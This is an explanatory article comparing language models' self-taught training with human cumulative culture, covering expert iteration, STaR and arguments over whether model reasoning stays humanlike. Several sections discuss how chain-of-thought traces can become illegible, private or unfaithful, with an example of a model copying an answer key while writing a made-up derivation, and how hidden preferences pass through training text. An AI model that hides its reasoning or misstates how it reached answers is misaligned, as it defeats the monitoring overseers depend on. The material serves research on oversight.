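# Self-taught training in language models compared with human cultural accumulation

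## What self-taught training and cumulative culture are

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since about 2022, a growing share of this later training has used the model's own output. The model produces many attempts at a problem, an automatic check picks out the good ones, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Any such training cycle is a self-taught loop.

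Human knowledge also grows by trial, selection and repetition, but over generations and across many people. Researchers who study human evolution call this process cumulative culture. Some writers liken self-taught training to cumulative culture and infer that the resulting models will keep reasoning in a humanlike and readable way, but others disagree.

### How a model trains on its own attempts

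In a simple word problem, a baker fills 7 boxes with 12 rolls each and then sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? The answer is 54.

A base model is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text. Given the baker's problem, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the text ends. The draws are random, so eight runs on the same problem usually give eight different continuations. One run may multiply 7 by 12, subtract 30 and finish with 54, while another adds 7 and 12. A base model may also write another exercise instead of answering, because textbook exercises often come in lists. The text a model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

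Sampling many times matters because a model that is usually wrong is sometimes right. If it solves the baker's problem in one attempt out of four, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%. Researchers call this probability pass@8, or pass@k for k attempts.

The older way to improve a base model is supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples. A person writes a solution such as "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 30 = 54. The answer is 54", and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make each token of that solution more probable. The model learns the person's wording as well as the method.

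Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the version that developers now use for mathematics and code. A checking function returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For a mathematics problem, the function uses a simple pattern-matching rule to find the final answer in an agreed place in the text, then compares it with the answer key. For code, it runs the program against test cases. The verifier is whatever decides which attempts count as good. It can be a checking function like these, a proof checker, a vote among the model's own answers, or another model. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

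Suppose that two of the eight attempts at the baker's problem end in 54. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt in proportion to its score. Only the final answers affect the scores, not the wording of the traces, so an attempt that reached 54 through two mistakes that happened to cancel out gets the same +1.73 as a clean solution.

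The cycle then repeats. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning usually goes through its data once or twice, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. In his account, behaviour that worked only occasionally in the base model becomes reliable.

Many training runs add a KL penalty (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who defined the measure). This term charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood before the run. Training then maximises

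$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for attempt $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price. The KL term is the average, over the model's own attempts, of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. Some invented numbers give a feel for it. Say that the trained model opens its trace with a certain phrase in 4 attempts out of 1,000, and that $\beta$ is 0.05. If the reference model used the phrase once in 1,000 attempts, the phrase adds about 0.07 to the charge on each attempt that contains it. If the reference model used it once in a million, it adds about 0.41. Strange wording is therefore expensive, but it can still pay if it raises the chance of a correct answer by enough. With $\beta$ at zero, an outcome reward leaves nothing in the objective that favours one wording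 over another.

Self-taught loops come in several kinds. In expert iteration, the model finds better answers by search or filtering and then trains to imitate them. With the baker's problem, it trains on the two attempts that ended in 54, as if a person had written them, and then samples again. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of 2022, is an early example. Other loops apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025. In a self-generated curriculum, the model also writes the problems, usually near the limit of what it can solve.

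### What cumulative culture is

Many animals learn from one another, and in some species neighbouring groups have different habits as a result. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued in 1999 that human culture differs because it accumulates improvements. Somebody invents a crude version of a tool or practice, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps for many generations, until someone improves it again. He compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forward but not back.

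Definitions multiplied after that, and Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed them and extracted four core criteria:

- Variation: a behaviour, or something that behaviour produces, changes.
- Social transmission: other individuals or groups learn the changed version.
- Improvement: the learned version performs better by some measure, such as a sharper blade or a shorter route.
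- Repetition: the cycle recurs in a way that yields improvement after improvement.

The criteria for cumulative culture exclude an individual who gets better alone and teaches nobody, because the gain is lost when that individual dies. They also exclude fashions in first names, which spread from person to person without improving anything. Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this doesn't count either, because the habit then stays the same.

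The core criteria are not very demanding, and homing pigeons have met them. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers next replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this swap until there had been five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of single birds or fixed pairs that flew the same course repeatedly. The pigeons did not meet the extended criteria, which Mesoudi and Thornton found only in humans: skills that depend on earlier skills, branching into separate traditions, recombination of those traditions, new uses for old inventions, and inventions that create new goals. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that the extended criteria explain human success more than the core criteria do.

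In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes gradually tuning a design, which runs up against a fixed limit, from using an additional physical effect, which allows further tuning. Derex's history of the bicycle shows both levels. Early riders pushed themselves along with their feet on the ground. Pedals and cranks on the front wheel added leverage, and makers then enlarged that wheel to travel farther per turn, until the machine became dangerously unstable. The chain drive ended this trade-off because speed no longer depended on the size of the wheel.

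Definitions of cumulative culture often add the condition that it produces behaviour one individual could not invent alone. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson wrote in 1996 that human cultures accumulate behaviours "that no single human individual could invent on their own". By contrast, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009), in *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, place chimpanzee traditions inside a "zone of latent solutions", meaning behaviour already within the species' cognitive repertoire. The condition is hard to test because nobody can raise a person without culture to see what they would invent. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, also point out that a chain of learners who finish a task sooner than a lone individual may only have learned faster, which would not show that the individual could never have reached the same result.

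### The two processes side by side

The last column of the table records whether the two processes match on each point.

| | Cumulative culture | Self-taught loop | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Behaviours and artefacts, through problem-solving, group interaction or copying errors | Attempts at a problem, through random sampling | Yes |
| What selects | People, who copy successful individuals or effective practices and alter what they copy | A verifier, which scores each attempt | In part |
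| What is retained | Practices, tools and texts that a population passes on | Changes to the model's parameters | No |
| Who the learner is | Another individual, often new to the skill | The model that made the attempts, or a copy of it | No |
| Who must understand the product | Nobody in full, but a learner must be able to take it up | Nobody | In part |

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, describes two forces that can push a tradition in the same direction. People may choose whom or what to copy, or they may reshape a story or technique they learn towards forms that human minds find natural. In self-taught training, a verifier with an answer key only selects, so any reshaping comes from the model's own tendencies, which it acquired largely from human text.

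The row on the learner matters for social transmission because, under the core criteria, learning that an individual never passes on is not culture. A single model that practises on its own attempts resembles that case. If developers instead train a fresh copy on one model's traces, information passes from one learner to another, although the two start out nearly identical.

People often rely on practices that they cannot explain. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal, and Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, explains that the alkali in the ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. Cooks told interviewers that the ash was just their "custom" and was not necessary, but each of them had learned to add it. A self-taught loop with an outcome reward works even if no reader could follow or repeat any of its traces.

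### What people still supply

"Self-taught" is a matter of degree. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires only that the training loop run without continuing human annotation or correction once it has started, and allows outside verifiers and even teacher models. People can contribute four separate things: the text used in pretraining (the initial training to predict text), demonstrations of how to solve problems, the problems themselves, and the answers or checkers.

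Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions uses all four. Expert iteration removes most of the demonstrations, although developers may put a few worked examples in the prompt to get usable traces at the start. Reinforcement learning from a bare base model can work without any demonstrations. Both methods usually keep human-written problems and a human-written answer key or checker. A self-generated curriculum removes the problems as well. It may also replace the written answers, either by running code to obtain them or by treating the model's most common answer as correct. Running code still depends on software that people wrote. Using the most common answer leaves the loop with no outside check on an error that most of the attempts share.

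The ambition behind self-taught training comes from board games. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AlphaGo, a Go program, learned from both human demonstrations and games against itself, and that its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman play without the demonstrations. The rules of a board game determine who has won, but tasks in ordinary language often have no such clear test of success. For language models, the same paper cites R-Zero, in which a "challenger" model writes tasks for a "solver", and SPICE, which draws its tasks from collections of human documents.

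None of these methods removes human text from the pretraining of models that reason in words. The closest exception is a small experiment by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Two models started from random parameters. A generator wrote short computer programs, and a learner trained to predict their output. The generator earned reward for programs whose output pushed the learner further in the direction it had already been improving, minus a KL penalty of the kind described above. The learner's predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily with more computation, even though neither model had trained on any of them. (The researchers used samples of text and DNA to choose the training settings.) The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Cowsik and colleagues do not regard the method as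 a replacement for natural data. They argue that models can learn general patterns such as copying and recursion from programs, but need data from a particular world to learn facts about it.

### Legible, faithful and humanlike

A trace that ends in the right answer can still present three different problems for a reader, and a claim that models "stay readable" may be about only one of them.

A trace is legible if a competent human reader can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the standard at "a typical, unaided human" and counts a trace that explores wrong paths as legible if the reader can keep up. This invented trace for the baker's problem fails that standard: "7 box by 12, 84 crate-sum; 卖 30, marinade down, 54." It switches into Chinese for "sell", which is called language mixing, and uses "marinade" in a sense no English speaker would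 recognise. It could still be an exact record of how the model reached 54. Drift is the movement of wording, word meanings or reasoning habits away from human usage during training.

A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. Suppose someone left the note "key: 54" under the problem and the model copied it, but wrote: "Seven boxes of twelve make 84. Taking away 30 leaves 54." The arithmetic is right, but the trace misstates where the answer came from. Researchers cannot detect this from the trace alone, and they cannot simply read the model's internal computation, so they test faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a method in which a predictor sees the model's trace and answer for one question, then guesses its answer to a slightly altered one. If the baker now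 sells 40 rolls and the note stays in place, a predictor following the trace would guess 44, but a model that copies the note will answer 54 again.

Faithfulness also differs from monitorability, which is whether an outside monitor can use the trace to detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other.

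A trace is humanlike if its steps, concepts or motives resemble those of human reasoning. This trace for subtracting 30 from 84 is not humanlike: "Divided by 5, 7 and 11, 84 leaves 4, 0 and 7, and 30 leaves 0, 2 and 8. The difference must leave 4, 5 and 10. The only number below 100 that does so is 54." A patient reader can check each sentence, and the trace may describe exactly what the model computed, but hardly anyone would subtract this way.

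## The argument that self-taught models will stay humanlike

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made an early case for optimism about self-taught loops in an online comment in 2022. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.) He was responding to the work that Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) later published as *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, in which a model trained on the answers that most of its own attempts agreed on. Pope thought that models of this kind, which reason in writing, looked easier to align than other plausible routes to very capable AI. His argument has four premises:

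- Starting point: a language model begins with a prior towards human cognition. Before any self-training, its habits already lean towards human ways of thinking.
- Medium: the model improves through human language. Pope preferred this to a system that starts from nothing and uses reinforcement learning to modify its own learning process.
- Inspection: each round trains the model to imitate a set of texts. People can read those texts and get a fairly good idea of where the round will move the model.
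- Convergence: people can also improve by practising without a teacher. Training to predict text did not guarantee that language models could do so, and Pope took their success as a sign that the two learn in similar ways.

He added that researchers could look for failures in current systems before anyone built dangerous ones. He conceded that reading the texts shows only the direction of one round, and that experiments would have to determine the compounded effect of many rounds.

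### How well the premises hold

The premise about the starting point is the most secure, since a base model's first attempts at a problem mostly look like something a person might write. But predicting human text constrains what a model writes more directly than how it computes it. Enough reward for odd wording can also outweigh the model's initial tendency to write like a person.

The premise about the medium is true of models that must write out a long line of reasoning to carry it forward. Most current models work this way, but developers can design models that don't.

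Inspection works best for the kind of loop Pope was discussing, in which the model imitates selected texts. Imitating a text $y$ moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which makes that text more probable. Reinforcement learning multiplies this gradient by the attempt's score. For a correct attempt with a positive score, the update is close to imitation, and a reader can see what the model is moving towards. A negative score reverses the direction, so the model becomes less likely to write that text, but a reader can't tell from the text what the model will write instead.

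Some evidence also suggests that training text can carry preferences no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) extends the result to ordinary prose. A teacher that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased unrelated text, and training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. When the text contradicted the preference, the increase was still 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The evidence also comes mainly from teachers and students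 built on the same model, but this limit doesn't rule out the effect in self-taught training, where a model always learns from itself or a closely related model.

Convergence is the weakest premise. AlphaZero also improved by practice, so this ability is not unique to humanlike learners. *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* offers a simpler explanation of why self-training works. Models are often better at verifying a response than at producing a correct one, so a model can check its own responses and learn to put more probability on those it already rates highly. That should work for any learner that judges better than it performs, whether or not it thinks like a person. Pope is right that failure would have counted against a similarity between models and people, but success is only weak evidence for it.

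### What happens over many rounds

A calculation shows why Pope was right to treat compounding separately. Suppose a model uses an odd phrase in 1% of its attempts. Attempts with the phrase are correct 60% of the time, and the rest are correct 50% of the time. If a filter keeps only correct attempts, about 1.2% of the texts in the next training set contain the phrase, and a person reading that set would probably see nothing unusual.

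Suppose that the model imitates each set exactly and that the two success rates stay the same. Each round then multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.2. The phrase appears in about 6% of attempts after 10 rounds, in more than half after 26 and in about 94% after 40. Real training is messier, and a KL penalty would slow the change. Still, a reader who checked each round on its own could miss a large shift that would be obvious from comparing the fortieth set with the first.

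Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied a different kind of self-modification loop. Six models each began with an empty system prompt, the standing instruction a model reads before a conversation. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt for itself, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, all six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity as stated values. These values persisted even in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions, although their wording kept changing.

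This is mildly encouraging for Pope, but it differs greatly from the case he was worried about. The models' parameters never changed, so the same trained model wrote every revision and could keep returning the prompt to familiar values. Stroganov also measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior. Many of the runs were short, with Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopping after one to three rounds.

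### The generator-discriminator gap

Pope also wrote in his 2022 comment that practice can fail when people cannot judge their own work, because they may spend years reinforcing their mistakes. He gave physics cranks and paranormal research as examples. Learners need some minimum competence before they can teach themselves. Small children can teach themselves to stack blocks because a fallen tower is an obvious failure.

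He later called this requirement a generator-discriminator gap, meaning that the learner must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. In a 2023 comment replying to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he described what amounts to expert iteration, in which a classifier selects the outputs to keep. The classifier may be a person, a program that runs the output, or a fine-tuned copy of the model. Developers can rebuild such a copy from the improved model after each round, which may make it a better judge.

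Let $c(y)$ be the chance that the classifier accepts output $y$. With perfect imitation and an unchanging classifier, the model after $n$ rounds satisfies

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,c(y)^n.$$

After $n$ rounds, the base model's preferences, $\pi_0$, have been applied once and the classifier's $n$ times. In the long run, the loop therefore favours the outputs that the classifier accepts most often, and the human prior affects only the relative odds of outputs that it accepts equally often. If the classifier checks only the final answer, two equally reliable ways of reaching it keep the relative odds they had in the base model. But if the stranger way is even slightly more reliable, its relative odds rise with every round.

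Pope expects most loops to stall because, in most fields, the classifier's scores eventually stop matching real quality. Board games and formal proofs are exceptions because their results can be tested, but there is no comparable test for which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. The pseudonymous writer harsimony had made a similar point about short stories in *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), arguing that quality can rise only until the filter no longer distinguishes very good stories from better ones. Mowshowitz worries more about errors than about this limit. He argues that a model trained against a classifier inherits the classifier's flaws, and that later rounds may amplify them.

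Studies of the gap support this caution. The survey by Yang and colleagues reports that the gap is not universal and varies with the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both generator and verifier. Some models also correct an error that a user shows them but miss the identical error in text they have just written. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) links the eventual plateau to falling diversity, since a verifier has little to choose between when a model's attempts all look alike.

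### Culture and humanity's rapid rise

Some alignment researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread across many fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. They often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humanity's jump in abilities had a specific cultural cause that AI development lacks.

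In Pope's account, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic change carries over to the next generation. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope's rough estimate assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He argued that human progress sped up sharply because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost. AI developers have no similar gain available, in his view, because they do not spend billions of learning steps on a model and then discard the results after each small change to its design.

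Pope did not rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems seeking out new training data for themselves. He compared this loosely to culture because the outputs of one generation are used to train the next. He expected alignment methods to mostly keep working through such progress.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought this history was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on information besides genes, including teaching, imitation and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If sending more information to the next generation were that valuable, ways to do it would probably have evolved long before humans. Perhaps some other change made extra transmission worthwhile, or perhaps culture began a second evolutionary search, running on human brains, that found fire, symbolic communication and specialised trade.

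Kulveit illustrated the difference by imagining that an early human could cast a spell by repeating one particular string of 128 bits, raising their fitness by 50%. A species might have plenty of capacity to transmit the string but not have the string, and its progress would jump when somebody stumbled on it. Kulveit argued that Pope's conclusion depended on understanding the mechanism, which Pope could not claim to do because nobody knows whether the real history was more like this or more like an increase in transmission capacity.

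Pope answered that the older channels were already full. They gave each generation a fixed head start, whereas culture could carry an ever-growing amount. This describes well how human culture differs from beaver dams, but it doesn't explain what made the difference possible, so Kulveit's objection stands. The objection also applies to anyone who cites human history as proof that AI will make a sudden jump.

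The dispute matters for the 2022 argument because Pope set a demanding standard for analogies. He told Mowshowitz that an analogy depends on whether two processes share a causal structure, and that surface similarity proves little. Mowshowitz had observed that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI as reasons to expect good outcomes. Pope replied that brains and current AI systems share causes that play similar roles in both, while evolution has a different structure. That may be true of learning within one brain, but culture involves many brains, each starting afresh and learning from others. A single model practising on its own attempts lacks that structure.

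### Byrnes's three ingredients

Pope's account of culture is mostly about how much information passes between generations. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also studies the brain, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that this leaves out most of what makes knowledge grow. He lists three ingredients: generating ideas and passing them on, selecting the better ones, and building on those without any fixed end. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or a machine to check their proofs.

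Byrnes then divides selection into two kinds. One uses new outside evidence, such as the result of an experiment or a proof checker. The other uses inner discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, mathematics without proof checkers uses only discernment, and most human progress uses both. Discernment can improve with practice, which Byrnes thinks the generator-discriminator gap fails to capture. He considers discernment essential in philosophy, strategy and other fields where no checker exists. He sees some truth in the cynical reply that these fields make little progress, but calls it much too strong.

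In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public AI models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. He accepted that they could often tell whether an idea made sense, but he thought their selection did not accumulate. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, and a scientific community can remove the mistake from its textbooks. A model could correct a mistake only within one context window (the limited text it can consider at once) or when developers trained it, and he saw that training as partly anchored to existing human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, uses a similar trio of variation, evaluation and selective retention, but according to The Context (2026) he thinks generative AI falls short on evaluation.

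Later systems routinely use outside evidence for selection in mathematics and programming, where answer keys and tests are available. Progress on inner discernment is less even. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without the true answers. A model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones while revising them. Models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the results of training with true answers. Other researchers have achieved useful self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so size does not fully explain the differences.

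Accumulation has also moved beyond the single context window. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that store memories, agents that summarise their earlier work and continue, and systems that update their own parameters while they work. Storage alone would not satisfy Byrnes, because bad ideas also have to be removed. In the longest of Stroganov's runs, GPT-4o kept elaborating its own prompt with items such as crisis frameworks, and the process gave it no signal that the returns were diminishing. The full set of ingredients is therefore most readily available where a checker can do the selecting, and much less assured elsewhere.

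A model with all three might not stay near its human starting point. Byrnes imagines a designer who built human beings 100,000 years ago, left them alone and came back in 2025. Their brains would be much the same, but she would find them using contraception, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Byrnes also reports the opposing view that people still enjoy sweet food and have children, so the designer should be fairly satisfied. On either view, cultural accumulation changed human life enormously while leaving people biologically almost unchanged. If self-taught training resembles culture, this is a reason to expect large departures from the human starting point over time.

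### Training on human text as a reason for readability

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a more careful version of Pope's first two premises. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written text. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each token comes from one pass through a fixed stack of layers, so reasoning that needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows has to go through the written trace.

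That shows why the trace matters. To explain why people should be able to read it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues appeal to a natural-language prior. A model trained to predict human writing does best if it uses words with the meanings people give them, and those meanings should carry over to its reasoning. They propose two conditions for treating an intermediate step as interpretable. First, training must have directly optimised the step to imitate human text or to look good to people. Second, other training incentives must be weak, and incentives that push against the prior are worse than those unrelated to it.

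An outcome reward does not depend on how a model words its reasoning. A penalty for long traces is more of a problem, because the model scores higher when it leaves out words that help a human reader. The argument that self-taught models will stay humanlike is therefore strong at the start of training but weakens as other pressures build up.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues work, makes this idea a practical measure by relaxing the second condition. A model's written steps qualify if the model first learned to produce material humans can understand, its outputs are still tokens whose meanings come from that training, and developers haven't directly repurposed those tokens to encode another kind of data. The steps still qualify after ordinary reinforcement learning, even with heavy length penalties and even if the trace becomes illegible in practice.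 Redwood built the measure to flag changes in architecture, so a low value doesn't mean that anyone can read the trace.

For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 h\rceil + \lceil\log_2 s\rceil + 17\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ is the width of the model's internal state and $s$ is the length of the text. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17)$, or 5,160. Writing a longer trace adds nothing, since each pass ends in a written token. Suppose instead that the same model passed its internal state straight from one step to the next for 1,000 steps, which researchers call latent reasoning. Its depth would be about 5.2 million. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

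Pope's premise about the medium would fail for a model that reasoned mainly in this latent way, no matter how humanlike its pretraining was. Redwood Research notes that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The reason is unclear, but public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of the cause.

### Who has to understand the product

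A more basic weakness in the comparison with culture is that a recipe or technique lasts only if other people can learn it. They may not know why it works, like the cooks who added ash to maize, but they must be able to copy it. A method that makes sense only to its inventor is usually lost when the inventor dies. Because each new learner must be able to copy what is passed on, culture stays within reach of ordinary human minds.

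A reasoning trace only needs to be useful to the model that writes it. At the start of training, the model handles human language better than any other code, so readable traces also tend to be effective. But training changes how the model writes and how it reads together, because both depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model begins to write "marinade" when a problem calls for subtraction, and also begins to subtract after reading "marinade". If that helps it reach correct answers, the habit can spread through its traces, whereas a human speaker would first have to persuade other people to accept the new meaning.

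Writing in tokens does slow the development of a private code. Each token is a discrete choice, and training does not pass fine adjustments back through it as it could through an internal state. The model has to produce an odd usage by chance before reward can strengthen it, which takes especially long if the code needs several unusual words to change meaning at once. Redwood Research therefore expects ordinary reinforcement learning to search mostly among outputs derived from pretraining.

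Developers could also restore something like the cultural test by training new models on old traces. How much this helps depends on the new model. A near-copy of the model that produced the traces may pick up patterns that people cannot see, as the subliminal learning experiments suggest. A model from an unrelated family would be a harder test, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* describes the evidence for hidden transmission between different models as mixed. Because neither learner is a person, success with either would show only that another model could use the trace.

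A defender of the analogy can point out that human specialists also write things outsiders cannot read. Chess players write "Nxe5+" to mean that a knight captures on e5 and gives check. Doctors, musicians and mathematicians have their own notations too, and nobody concludes that they have stopped thinking like human beings. By this reasoning, a compressed or peculiar trace may be a sign of expertise.

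The reply is a good defence of the claim that thinking will stay humanlike, but not of the claim that traces will stay legible to an ordinary reader. People also have to be able to teach specialist notation to one another. A beginner can learn chess notation in an afternoon because players agree on what the symbols mean. Private notes are closer to a reasoning trace, because both need to make sense only to their writer. Even so, the writer can usually expand the notes, and a colleague can compare the expansion with the finished work. A model can expand its trace too, but the expansion is also model-written and may not be faithful.

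Researchers could test the comparison with specialists by giving people a large set of strange traces, letting them study how the model uses its unusual words, and then asking them to predict the next step in traces they have not seen. If people improve with practice, the traces are a shorthand that people can learn. If the words have no stable meaning across traces, or if their meanings do not help anyone follow the reasoning, the comparison does not hold.

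## Training on the model's own correct answers

Pope's 2022 argument was about loops in which a model imitates a selection of its own texts. The general method is expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it with the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges.

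### Expert iteration in a board game

The method pairs two players of different speeds. The apprentice is a neural network that takes a position and immediately assigns a probability to every move. The expert is a tree search, a slower program that simulates thousands of continuations before it settles on a move. One round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a set of positions.
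2. The expert searches from each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict those records.
4. The new apprentice goes into the expert, where it guides the next round of search.

In the fourth step, the search rates a move $a$ in position $s$ by

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}.$$

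Here $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move there, and $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from those trials. The first term is the move's average result, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The third adds the apprentice's probability for the move, $\hat{\pi}$, with weight $w$. Because this term shrinks as trials accumulate, the apprentice mostly influences which moves the search tries first, and the results of the simulated games can outweigh it.

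A search with a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%. Later apprentices, which choose moves without any search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program learned from no human games. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the algorithm.

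The expert's strength limits how far an apprentice can get in one round. Search can keep raising that limit because it plays out moves under the real rules and can find a strong move that the apprentice rated very low. Most versions for language models replace search with repeated sampling and a filter, which is a weaker expert because it can only pick from texts the model already produces.

### STaR

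Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, adapted the idea to written reasoning. They started from GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and sets of questions that came with answers but no worked solutions. Their loop has four steps:

1. Put a few worked examples in the prompt (ten for one of the tasks), add a question, and let the model write a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
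3. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on those traces.
4. Use the fine-tuned model to attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

To avoid overfitting, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-J model afresh in each round of STaR. Only text therefore passes from one copy of the model to the next, which makes STaR slightly closer to cultural transmission than a single model that keeps practising.

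A question that the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to this loop. STaR addresses this with a step called rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write a trace leading to it. In the baker's problem, they would tell the model that the answer is 54 and ask how to get there. If the new trace reached the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found the solution unaided.

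They tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
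| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The best CommonsenseQA result nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K, where it supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training problems. The GSM8K run was long, with 36 rounds before rationalization was added and 10 more with it.

The third task was adding numbers of up to five digits, with the carries written out. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums went from under 1% to 32% in one round, and overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. A model trained on answers alone reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

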